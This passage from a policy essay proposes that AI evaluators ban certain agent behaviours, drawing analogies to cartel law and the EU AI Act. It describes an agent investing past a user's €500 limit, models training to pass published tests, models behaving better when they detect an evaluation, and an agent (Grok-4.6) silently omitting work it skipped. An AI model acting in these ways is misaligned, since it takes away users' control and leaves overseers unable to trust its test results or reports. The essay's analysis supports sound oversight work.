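Evaluators can, however, ban an agent from exceeding a user's limit. If someone tells an agent to risk no more than €500 and it invests €5,000, an evaluator can recognize the violation from the instruction and the transaction record. The agent has needlessly taken away the user's control over how much is at risk, since it could have asked for permission. A profit would be no defense, just as cartel members cannot defend themselves by showing that customers did not pay more. The developer could still argue that the instruction was ambiguous, or that a €500 investment had grown to €600.

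### The lack of a long record

Judges learned to condemn cartels from decades of cases, but AI agents are too new for evaluators to have comparable experience. The record is short even for practices that EU law already bans. When the Commission consulted member states in 2025 for its review of the list of banned practices, most of those present at the relevant meeting saw no need to change it. They pointed out that the bans had applied only since February 2025 and that authorities could not yet enforce them, so there was little practical experience.

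The European Commission also looked at a database of 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly taken from media coverage. The descriptions were often too brief to classify precisely, so the Commission used phrases such as "substantial part" instead of exact proportions. A database like this can show that a behavior has hurt people, but not how often it does.

This is a serious objection, since *Dr. Miles* shows how long a ban based on little experience can last. The best reply is that evaluators need experience of how a behavior causes harm, and that experience may be much older than the technology. People have long dealt with contractors who say a job is finished when it is not. The law can also apply old principles to new systems. Customers relied on companies' false statements before chatbots existed, and Petrova and Burden mention that Air Canada was held liable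 after its chatbot invented a policy on bereavement fares.

The EU's new bans support this reply. AI tools for making intimate images are recent, but the harm of child sexual abuse material was already well known. The Commission's review identified a possible gap in the law in this area, according to the Portuguese government's summary, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*.

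People's long experience with flatterers is a weaker guide to flattery by AI, because no human flatterer has talked to hundreds of millions of people a week. For risk-taking, the historical record supports studying outcomes, because it includes both ruined and successful investors.

Regular review can limit the damage from mistakes. The AI Act requires the Commission to assess the list of banned practices every year, although only new legislation can change it. Evaluators can revise their own lists much faster, and should do so when outcome data suggest that a banned behavior is harmless or that an apparently harmless one hurts people.

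### Training to the test

Publishing a list also lets developers train for what is on it. This is good if models learn to stop making false claims, but they might learn only to pass the tests. Suppose half of all models are harmful, and 80% of the harmless ones and 10% of the harmful ones pass a test. A model that passes then has an 11% chance of being harmful. If training to the test raises the pass rate of harmful models to 60%, that chance rises to 43%, although the test itself is unchanged.

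Developers already have plenty of published test material they could train on. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* released its questions, scoring guides and the instructions used to write the questions and guides, and Petrova and Burden released their scenarios. Models already did so well on Petrova and Burden's tests of refusing harmful requests and not hiding their abilities that the researchers could not tell whether the models were good or the scenarios were too easy. If developers train on these scenarios, that training could also explain high scores.

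Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing the rule but keeping the test questions private. Similarly, firms know that price-fixing is illegal without knowing which offices investigators will search. Outsiders cannot easily check whether private questions are fair, but an independent reviewer could inspect them.

A better protection is to check behavior in use. Evaluators can compare an agent's reports with its actions in real tasks, so a developer can reliably pass only by making the reports accurate. This is another reason to ban only behaviors that evaluators can recognize from the conduct and its context. Under the EU's new bans, a provider also needs safeguards that correct misuse people observe or report later, so a single test before release is not enough.

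A model might behave better when it detects an evaluation. The European Commission gives this as an example of a deceptive technique, and says that Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act may prohibit such a system if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Evaluators have good reason to be stricter and disregard the model's passes without waiting for evidence of harm, because behaving well only during tests makes the rest of its results unreliable.

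Developers might also satisfy the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. If evaluators ban only explicit false claims, training may produce agents that don't report the work they skipped. Grok-4.6 did this in the experiment with unopened files, though nothing suggests that its developer trained it to. A presumption against misleading silence would cover such agents, but evaluators and developers would then have to argue about what a user could reasonably have understood from the report.
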